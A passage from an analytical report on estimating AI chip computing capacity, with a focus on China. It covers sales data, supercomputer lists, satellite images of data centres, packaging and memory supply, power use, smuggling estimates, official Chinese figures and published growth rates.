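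Fubon's figure is 9% higher than that annual rate. The true gap is probably larger, because Nvidia's sales were lower at the start of the year. Fubon may have included cheaper GPUs or assumed a lower average price. If Fubon had counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, as Huang does, its total would be 4.1 million GPUs, far too few to account for Nvidia's revenue at these prices.

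Market shares are a looser check. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia had 61% of the capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025 and 77% of the spending. The 70% falls between the two, but Tom's Hardware does not specify whether it is a share of spending, chips or computing power.

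## Physical evidence from clusters, data centres, components and electricity

Counts based on revenue depend on chip prices that outsiders have to estimate. Researchers can also estimate computing capacity from physical evidence, such as named supercomputers, cooling towers, memory output and electricity use. These methods also have gaps, and several still rely partly on sales data.

### Lists of machines

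The best-known list of supercomputers is the TOP500, which has ranked the world's fastest since 1993. Owners run LINPACK, a program that solves a huge set of linear equations, and submit the speed their machine reached. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues explain why the list misses most AI hardware. Entry is voluntary, and the test uses time when the machine could be earning money. Cloud companies, which own many of the largest AI systems, have little reason to enter. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid attention from US regulators.

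LINPACK also measures the wrong kind of arithmetic for AI, because the benchmark requires 64-bit numbers. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK speeds, at 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. But with 8-bit numbers, Eagle is almost seven times as fast as Fugaku, which has no GPUs.

Pilz and colleagues therefore compiled their own list. They searched the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, which gave about 2,500 candidates for people to check. A system qualified if it was on a single campus and, when it began operating, was at least 1% as fast as the leading AI supercomputer. The list includes just over 500 systems from the search period and 225 older ones. The researchers excluded planned systems,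 likely duplicates and doubtful cases from their totals, which left 470.

They measured growth on a smaller group, the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started:

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold |
| Power needed | 2.0-fold |
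| Speed per watt | 1.34-fold |

Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the leading cluster in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware, and it needed about 300 megawatts (MW) of power.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They reached that range by comparing the list with four sets of outside figures:

| Compared with | Share on the list |
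|---|---|
| Public estimates of AI chips produced up to 2025 | 9–12.5% |
| Reported chip holdings of eight large companies | 14–16% |
| IDC's estimates for China, 2020–2024 | 10–20% |
| Systems behind the 25 largest known training runs | About half |

The share is much higher for training runs, partly because records of those runs were among the sources for the list. Coverage also varies greatly by owner and chip. The list has 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned but none of Apple's, and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. For H100s and H200s together, the share is between 20% and 37%. The range is wide because estimates of Nvidia's production ran from 2.5 million to 4.5 million.

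Epoch AI's later sales figures support the 10–20% range. The list's 830,000 H100s and H200s and 234,000 A100s amount to about 0.9 million H100e. Subtracting 2025's additions from the world's stock at the end of that year leaves about 6.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, so the listed chips made up about 14% of the total.

A list of known machines gives a lower bound on total capacity, and here that bound is very low. Dividing the listed capacity by the estimated share of the total that it covers would not give an independent central estimate, because that share is derived largely from estimates of chip production.

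### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI points out that the cooling equipment of large data centres is hard to hide, which makes the sites easier to find than to count from announcements. Its database covered 86 of them in September 2026. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the database held 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

To tell an AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images, analysts look for a combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists their number and size. Backup power is sometimes designed to match the site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it increasingly falls short.

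The estimate then takes two steps. The first converts cooling into IT power, meaning the power that the computing equipment draws:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To find the capacity of one unit, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using features such as the number and diameter of the fans. The second step converts power into chips:

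number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers usually allow three gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling, which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

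144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e for the whole site.

The second step is less certain because images do not show which chips are inside. When the owner has not named the chips, Epoch AI assumes that a company installs chips one quarter after buying them. It thinks Omaha holds four kinds of TPU, which differ widely in speed. It also projects that the site's IT power will rise by two-thirds and its computing capacity 4.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028, so nearly all of the projected growth depends on assumptions about future chips.

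The cooling model can also be inaccurate. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of it. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model using those same figures, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size.

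Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range of estimates. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, based on sources such as company statements, the cooling equipment and the number of chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Amazon's standard buildings are harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Even a good count at known sites can lead to a misleading total, as happened when Epoch AI estimated the number of Trainium2 chips by assuming that two sites held half of them.

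Few outsiders have published separate figures to check these against. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that images provide independent verification of permits and company statements, but the study builds on Epoch AI's project. The research firm SemiAnalysis does its own count and gets different results. Datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI listed Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

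For a single site, this method gives a central estimate. The total for all known sites is a lower bound because many smaller data centres are missing. Epoch AI's growth rates imply that roughly 42 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of September 2026. If most of those chips were running by early December, 46% coverage implies that the listed sites held about 19 million H100e. This lower bound is much more useful than the one from the older list of supercomputers, but it still depends on sales data for the type of chip in many buildings.

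### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Estimating a site's capacity requires a lot of judgement, as with Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus has 81,000 H100e of computing capacity and 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100e.

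Epoch AI dated each building from images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Building 1 was running by June 2025, Building 4 by May 2026 and Building 5 by August 2026. The main sign that a building was running was a coloured smear over the fans of its cooling towers, which appears when the fans are turning. Water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside were further signs. Epoch AI raised its estimate for the campus from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e when it judged that Building 5 was running. Turning fans show that a building is in use, but not how many of its racks contain chips.

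To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplied the buildings' capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the whole Horinger district. Huawei's own rate could be quite different. If its three working buildings were full, they would hold about 107,000 H100e.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI estimated the campus had 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 H100e, supply nearly all of the computing capacity. The three working buildings and a fourth that is almost ready can support 286 MW. Epoch AI compared this with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

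The substation figure supports the allowance for empty racks. At 76% occupancy, the four buildings would need about 217 MW for computing equipment. Epoch AI usually assumes that cooling and electrical losses add 20–40% at peak, which brings the total to 260–304 MW. Full buildings would need at least 343 MW, more than the substation could deliver. This inference depends on the substation being the campus's only source of power and on the 286 MW referring to computing equipment alone.

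Official figures for the district are harder to reconcile with the estimate. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports 62 data-centre projects at various stages and an installed capacity of about 150,000 petaflops, of which 146,000 (1.46 × 10^20 operations per second) are for AI. It does not give the number format. Huawei's campus alone comes to 1.6 × 10^20 at 8 bits, which exceeds the official total for the district, or 0.8 × 10^20 at 16 bits, which is 55% of the official AI capacity. The estimate is therefore compatible with the official figures if officials counted at 16 bits, but not if they counted at 8.

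Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia, larger than Horinger and possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100e on 221 MW. It also appears to use the 910C, but its estimated capacity per megawatt is 17% higher than Horinger's. Horinger's few older chips explain only part of that gap, so the conversion from megawatts to chips is uncertain even when the main chip type is known.

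### Packaging and memory as a ceiling

A modern AI chip needs three scarce components. The logic die is the processor itself. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a shared base, and nearly all high-end AI chips use a TSMC process for this called CoWoS. TSMC controls almost all the capacity for CoWoS, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory. New production lines take time to build, so the supply of either component limits how many AI chips all the designers together can make:

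maximum chips = packaging wafers × chips per wafer × share that pass testing

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later, and assumes steady growth in between. For memory, it uses Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market in 2025. It then calculates how much of each component Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon needed for the chips in its sales database. The last column below shows how many more chips of the same kinds these four companies could have made if they had used the entire supply.

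| Component | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | Room for more chips |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 90% | 11% |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 15% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | About tenfold output |

Logic wafers set no practical limit, because makers of phone and computer processors buy most of them and AI chip designers could in principle outbid those companies. Epoch AI also published a version that assumes different production delays, in which the four designers used over 90% of both packaging and memory and about 12% of logic wafers. Both versions put the ceiling for 2025 only slightly above the number of chips in the sales database.

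The component data are therefore a good test of whether the chip counts are too low. If the four designers had made 30% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, they would have needed 113% of the world's packaging and 117% of its memory. Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts the probability that its estimated demand exceeds supply in 2025 at about 0% for packaging and 5% for memory.

The test is much weaker at detecting an overestimate of the number of chips. If the true number were 30% lower, the designers would have used about 61% of the packaging, which is physically possible. The main evidence against this is that TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said packaging was sold out through 2025. The chip counts and the component demand figures rely on the same sales data, so agreement between them does not confirm either. Only the supply figures are separate evidence, and the analysts' range for packaging capacity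 is about 7% either way.

The tightest component has changed from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98–99% of the packaging supply around the start of 2025, but only 83–86% from the second quarter, after TSMC had expanded. Their share of the memory supply rose from 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025. Newer chips carry far more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times as much as the H100's 80, but is only about 2.5 times as fast. The number of H100e that a given memory supply can support therefore depends on the mix of chips. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52% of spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

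Chip generations also compete for these supplies. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that making more H200s for China would leave less memory and packaging for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Huawei can make fewer chips than Nvidia because export controls limit its access to foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

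Component data cover all the chips that companies have made, including unsold ones. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. US export controls also left it with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, which have about a seventh of the H100's speed. Together these come to about 0.8 million H100e, or 4% of the 21 million that customers had bought by then. A count of production should exceed a count of sales by at least that much.

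The same data offer a rough check on growth in 2026. Analysts expected packaging capacity to reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, which implies about 1.6 times as many wafers over the year as in 2025. If sales measured in H100e grew 2.5-fold, each wafer had to carry about 1.6 times as much computing capacity. Faster chips could provide that increase, as they did for Google's TPUs in 2026. Without faster chips, packaging capacity would have been too low for 2.5-fold growth.

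### Converting gigawatts into chips

A power figure can refer to the chips, to all the computing equipment, or to the whole facility. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the equipment, such as ordinary processors, network switches and storage, roughly doubles that, and Pilz and colleagues use a factor of 2.03. Cooling and electrical losses come on top. Engineers express these as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment:

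facility power = chip power × 2.03 × PUE

Pilz and colleagues took their PUE values from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report. The report gives 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in 2023 and 1.43 for the average US data centre. Extending the trend to 2025 gave 1.10 for AI facilities. With that value, the formula gives 313 MW for 200,000 H100s, close to the 300 MW that Pilz and colleagues report for Colossus.

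These are annual averages, and a site needs more cooling on a hot day. For peak power, Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners. The table uses 1.2 throughout, except for New Carlisle, where Epoch AI gives a total of about 1.1 GW for 700,000 H100e. For the GB200, which draws up to 1,200 watts, the table uses Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 instead of 2.03.

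| Hardware or site | Million H100e per GW of chip power | Per GW of IT power | Per GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.43 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| GB200 | 2.11 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Google, Omaha | – | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | – | – | 0.64 |
| Huawei, Horinger | – | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Dividing a facility's power by an H100's 700 watts would overstate the number of chips by a factor of 2.4. Assuming the wrong chip can cause a similarly large error, since a gigawatt of GB200s has 2.5 times the computing capacity of a gigawatt at Horinger.

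The 21 million H100e at the end of 2025 would need about 21 GW of facility power if they were all as efficient as GB200s, and 36 GW if they were all H100s. The true figure was probably between the two, because GB200s and GB300s made up about 40% of the stock. At the same ratios, 42 million H100e would need 42 to 72 GW, probably nearer the lower end because most of the chips were new. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes AI's power use in July 2026 as tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York State. That agrees with these figures, but Epoch AI's chip and power estimates share much of their data.

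National and international electricity statistics are more independent, but they cover every kind of data centre. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 GW. That would be enough to run about 28 million H100s at full power. The world's stock at the end of that year was about 6.5 million H100e, which would have needed 11 GW. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that data centres in the United States used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 20 GW. That would be enough for nearly 12 million H100s, at a time when the whole world had about 2 million H100e.

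Total electricity use therefore sets only a very loose upper limit on the number of chips. Ordinary servers used much of the power, and partly idle chips draw less than their maximum, so the same electricity could support more of them. These statistics could be used to rule out a chip count that was ten times too high, but not one that was twice too high.

Power figures that cover only AI equipment can support a central estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts into computing capacity by assuming that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation. This conversion needs regular updating because capacity per watt at the largest sites has risen by about 40% a year. Since mid-2024, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every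 seven. Applying the H100's capacity per watt to a gigawatt of GB200s would underestimate their capacity by about 40%.

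## Estimates from workloads and trade records in China

Sales records are least useful for China. It bought some of its AI hardware from foreign companies that report their revenue, but much of the rest was supplied by Chinese designers that publish little, smuggled in, or rented in data centres abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China's AI clusters as lower bounds because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden. Researchers have therefore tried other methods, such as comparing customs records and estimating capacity from the tasks that China's chips perform.

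### Four ways to obtain chips

In 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published two estimates on consecutive days. The first, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up the supply from four sources through about the end of 2025.

| Source of capacity | Million H100e | 90% interval | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 | 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, worth 0.22 million H100e |
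| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 | Chips smuggled in 2025 |
| Chinese designs | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 | Huawei, with 0.70 million H100e |
| Foreign data centres used remotely | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 | Sites in Southeast Asia |
| Total | 2.84 | 1.8–4.8 | |

The companion article gives the total as 2.7 million, and ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave 2.5 to 2.8 million for the two estimates together. Only about 1.8 million H100e of the total is physically in China.

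The interval for the total is probably too wide, because its ends are the separate sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors were independent, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

Remote access is the largest item and the hardest to check. ChinaTalk started from reported projects, such as a cluster Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the result to account for unreported ones. It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves companies based in China, but none would answer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts total rentable capacity at about 9 million H100e, which is far too high a ceiling to narrow the estimate.

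China's share is larger when measured in chips than in H100e. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that China has 4.6 million AI chips and the United States has 14.3 million. ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China is similar, but those chips average only about 0.4 H100e each. Measuring in H100e undervalues the H20 in particular, because its fast memory makes it much better at inference than its arithmetic speed suggests.

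### Huawei's output in 2025

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed capacity, and estimates of its 2025 output differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, according to Investing.com's *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025). Three months later, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 805,000, of which 653,000 were the newer 910C and the rest the 910B. Bernstein estimated 700,000.

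Much of the disagreement may be about which chips to count. Patel and colleagues include chips made with silicon from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and drew on this stockpile while the Chinese manufacturer SMIC struggled to raise its own output. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B one, so the 2025 output needed:

653,000 × 2 + 152,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies

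In theory, the stockpile could have covered this and all of Huawei's 2024 output without any dies from SMIC. Kessler was describing production capacity, and Epoch AI suggests that his figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. If so, both numbers could be right.

Patel and colleagues nevertheless think that 200,000 is far too low. They argue that SMIC could make more than a million dies by giving Huawei a single-digit percentage of its advanced production, and that memory was the limit. China had acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the US announcing controls on memory and enforcing them.

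The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls an output of 800,000 a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimates. That description does not fit the SemiAnalysis or Bernstein figures. Epoch AI also uses about 800,000, but its total is not independent of SemiAnalysis's estimate, because it uses the SemiAnalysis figure for the 910C, which it chose for its detail.

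Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. If Huawei made only 200,000 chips, all 910Cs, its output would equal about 150,000 H100e. The difference is 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but about a fifth of the capacity inside China.

Patel and colleagues expected China to produce enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips in 2026, while Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 that year.

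### Smuggling and the gap in Malaysia's trade records

Estimates of smuggling start from reported cases. For 2024, ChinaTalk used a figure of 140,000 smuggled chips, taken from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. For 2025, its own simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100 equivalents. The median rose to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

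Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI reduces this for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light, about 25%. The median result is 530,000.
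- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, which it puts at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number of chips that each one sells. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result is 700,000.

The detection rate is largely a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Changing it from 80% to 10% would raise the first estimate eightfold. The second estimate is based heavily on the CNAS study, which ChinaTalk also used heavily, so the two organisations' totals are not independent.

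A more recent allegation could raise both totals. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, into a network that allegedly moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips to China. Reuters could not verify the claim. The diversion cases Epoch AI had listed in April 2026 totaled about 157,000 chips.

Trade statistics offer another check, because the exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI said the pattern was consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

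Smuggling would explain the direction of the gap. Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced US AI chips since 2025, so a smuggler has a reason to hide them from Malaysian customs. Selling such chips is legal in China, so an importer there has much less reason to lie. In October 2026, for example, customs officers at Malaysia's main airport seized 30 AI servers that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

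The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer that had received it legally in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). But one rack is worth only about a thousandth of the $3.2 billion gap.

Several lawful explanations could account for part of the gap:

- **Shipping costs.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not. This normally adds a few per cent, so it cannot explain a sixfold difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* finds a cumulative gap of just 1.3% between US and Chinese records of their trade from 2018 to 2024, although larger gaps in individual years partly cancelled out.
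- **Indirect routes.** China can record a server as Malaysian because a factory there assembled it, while Malaysia records an export to Singapore or Hong Kong, the next stop. Supermicro's new plant in Johor can ship up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). Some of the cargo could have been legal, since China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States banned them in April 2025. If 18% of these had arrived in Malaysian-made servers by indirect routes, they would fill the gap.
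- **Customs categories.** The international customs heading for computers covers laptops as well as AI servers, and two countries may classify the same machine differently.
- **Goods in transit.** Cargo that only passes through a free-trade zone may never appear in Malaysia's export statistics, whether or not it is legal.

Malaysia received enough hardware for smuggling on this scale. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But that total includes equipment for Malaysia's own new data centres.

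Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap reflected smuggled hardware, it would explain only part of Epoch AI's estimated total of 660,000 H100e. That sum would buy about 90,000 H100e (14% of the total) at $35,000 per chip for complete H100 servers, or about 190,000 (29%) at $3 million per rack of 72 GB200s. The trade data make large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more plausible, but they cannot measure all smuggling into China.

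### Working backwards from demand

A demand-side estimate starts with the work that people want AI to do and calculates how many chips it requires. In the companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino applied this method to China:

1. Inference needs the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously.
2. Chips assigned to inference are busy about 55% of the time, so the work needs 431,000 H100e.
3. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
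4. Only about 20% of China's chips are in use at a given moment, so the whole fleet is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or about 2.8 million H100e.

The inference figure is the sum of many uses, the largest of which is work for businesses, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk derived this number from American data. OpenAI had disclosed that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a year, and that about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Together they used at least 290 trillion tokens, which would take about 41,000 H100e a year to process at 800,000 tokens per H100e per hour. Corvino then added guesses for other American companies and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much. A result of 50,000 implies an American total of 125,000 H100e, and the disclosed data account for only about a third of that.

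Other inputs are weaker still. ChinaTalk assigns 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial systems, and calls this its least reliable number. It also assigns only 1,000 H100e to 300 million casual users, assuming 1,000 tokens a day each. At the rate used for businesses, these users would need about 15,600 H100e. Casual queries may run on smaller models, but those models would have to be about 16 times as efficient to explain the difference. Correcting this error would add only about 0.13 million H100e to the final total.

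For training, ChinaTalk started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. It raised this by half for suspected under-reporting and estimated how many such runs China's laboratories carry out, which gave a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. ChinaTalk assumed that training chips work for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours, so this training would need 128,000 H100e.

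The total depends heavily on the two utilisation rates. ChinaTalk gives ranges of 40–70% for inference chips and 10–30% for the whole fleet. The table shows the total for each combination of rates, in millions of H100e.

| Share of the fleet in use | Inference chips 40% busy | 55% busy | 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

ChinaTalk warns that a change of one percentage point in the fleet rate moves the total by about 186,000 H100e. That figure is an average over rates from 10% to 30%. The effect is about 140,000 H100e near 20% and about 500,000 near 10%.

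### Whether idle time counts twice

The total of 558,000 H100e already allows for idle time, because Corvino divided inference work by 55% and assumed that training chips go eight months a year without a training run. Dividing that total by 20% is correct only if 20% is the share of all chips that are in service, however busy they are. ChinaTalk describes this division as an allowance for chips in reserve, in transit, between runs or not yet fully online. The training figure already includes time between runs, so at least some of that time is counted twice.

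The total depends on what the 20% measures:

| Meaning of the 20% | H100e to divide by 0.20 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in service, busy or not | 558,000 | 2.8 million |
| Chips switched on at a given moment | 473,000 | 2.4 million |
| Work done as a share of full capacity | 271,000 | 1.4 million |

The second row replaces the 128,000 training chips with the average number running at once, about 43,000. The third counts only the work done, 237,000 H100e of inference and 34,000 of training. ChinaTalk defines utilisation as the share of the fleet "operating at a given moment", which fits the second row best. If the people who suggested 20% were thinking of ordinary utilisation figures, the third row would be right and the published total would be double the correct figure.

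### What the matching totals prove

The two ChinaTalk authors did not compare numbers until both had finished, so neither adjusted a result to fit the other's. The match is still weak evidence, because with 558,000 H100e in service, any fleet rate from 12% to 31% gives a total inside the supply-side interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That covers almost all of the range that Corvino considered reasonable, so the two estimates would probably have seemed to agree even if 20% were wrong.

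The totals are also hard to reconcile in detail. The supply estimate includes 1.03 million H100e in foreign data centres. If Chinese companies had put just 54% of these into service, they would have met the entire estimated demand of 558,000 H100e, leaving no work for the 1.8 million H100e inside China. Companies that rent chips have a strong reason to use them. Either demand was higher than Corvino estimated, or much of the rented capacity was not yet running, or the supply estimate is too high.

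ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten. The supply estimate deserves more weight because outsiders can check several of its parts against company reports, while the demand estimate depends mainly on an unpublished utilisation rate.

### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes totals for "computing power" in exaFLOP/s (10^18 operations per second), which Chinese sources write as EFLOPS. The overall total includes ordinary servers and supercomputers, and the part meant for AI is called "intelligent computing power". In Jiangsu province, for example, this part made up 65.51 of 88.29 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

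| Date | Intelligent computing power (exaFLOP/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90, out of 280 in total | Chinese Academy of Engineering |
| June 2025 | 788 | Gu |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Xinhua |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Xinhua Daily Telegraph |

These figures do not form a consistent series. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) and Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, both cite the industry ministry, but their figures together imply almost ninefold growth in six months. The ministry probably changed its definition or its number format. AI chips perform 16-bit operations many times faster than 32-bit ones, so a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit could explain the jump.

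The figure of 1,590, which Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) attributes to the same ministry, cannot be safely converted to H100e without knowing the number format. It equals 1.6 million H100e if the operations are 16-bit, 0.8 million if they are 8-bit, and 24 million if they are standard 32-bit. The 16-bit result is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China, but it would not be an independent check if the format were chosen to match that estimate. Official figures for the Horinger district, where Huawei has its data centre, present the same problem.

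Later announcements are only slightly clearer. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives no number format for the March figure. A brief news item, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, specifies 16-bit operations for a July 2026 total of 2,450 exaFLOP/s, or about 2.5 million H100e. Even so, the total does not show which chips officials counted, whether they included smuggled hardware, or how much of the equipment was running. Operators had connected only 59% of the July capacity to the national monitoring platform.

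## How fast capacity is growing and why published rates differ

Published growth rates for the world's AI computing capacity range from 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold a year. All are well above the 61% and 86% a year that Hilbert and López found for computers before 2007. Over two years, the lowest rate multiplies capacity by about 5 and the highest by about 21. Every rate below comes from Epoch AI, and they differ because it measured different things.

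| Quantity | Metric | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of Nvidia chips | Peak speed | Since 2019 | 2.3-fold | – | 2025 |
| Capacity of all major designers | Peak 8-bit speed | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 2.7–4.1 | January 2026 |
| New capacity sold each quarter | Peak 8-bit speed | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | – | October 2026 |
| Stock of all chips | Peak 8-bit speed | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | – | November 2026 |
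| Chips shipped since 2022 | Memory bandwidth | Since 2022 | 4.1-fold | 4.0–4.5 | 2026 |
| Stock of all chips | Capacity to serve AI agents | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 4.2–5.1 | November 2026 |

The Nvidia rate dates from 2025, the year that Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reviews. The other rates draw on the later database of chip sales.

### The surge of 2023

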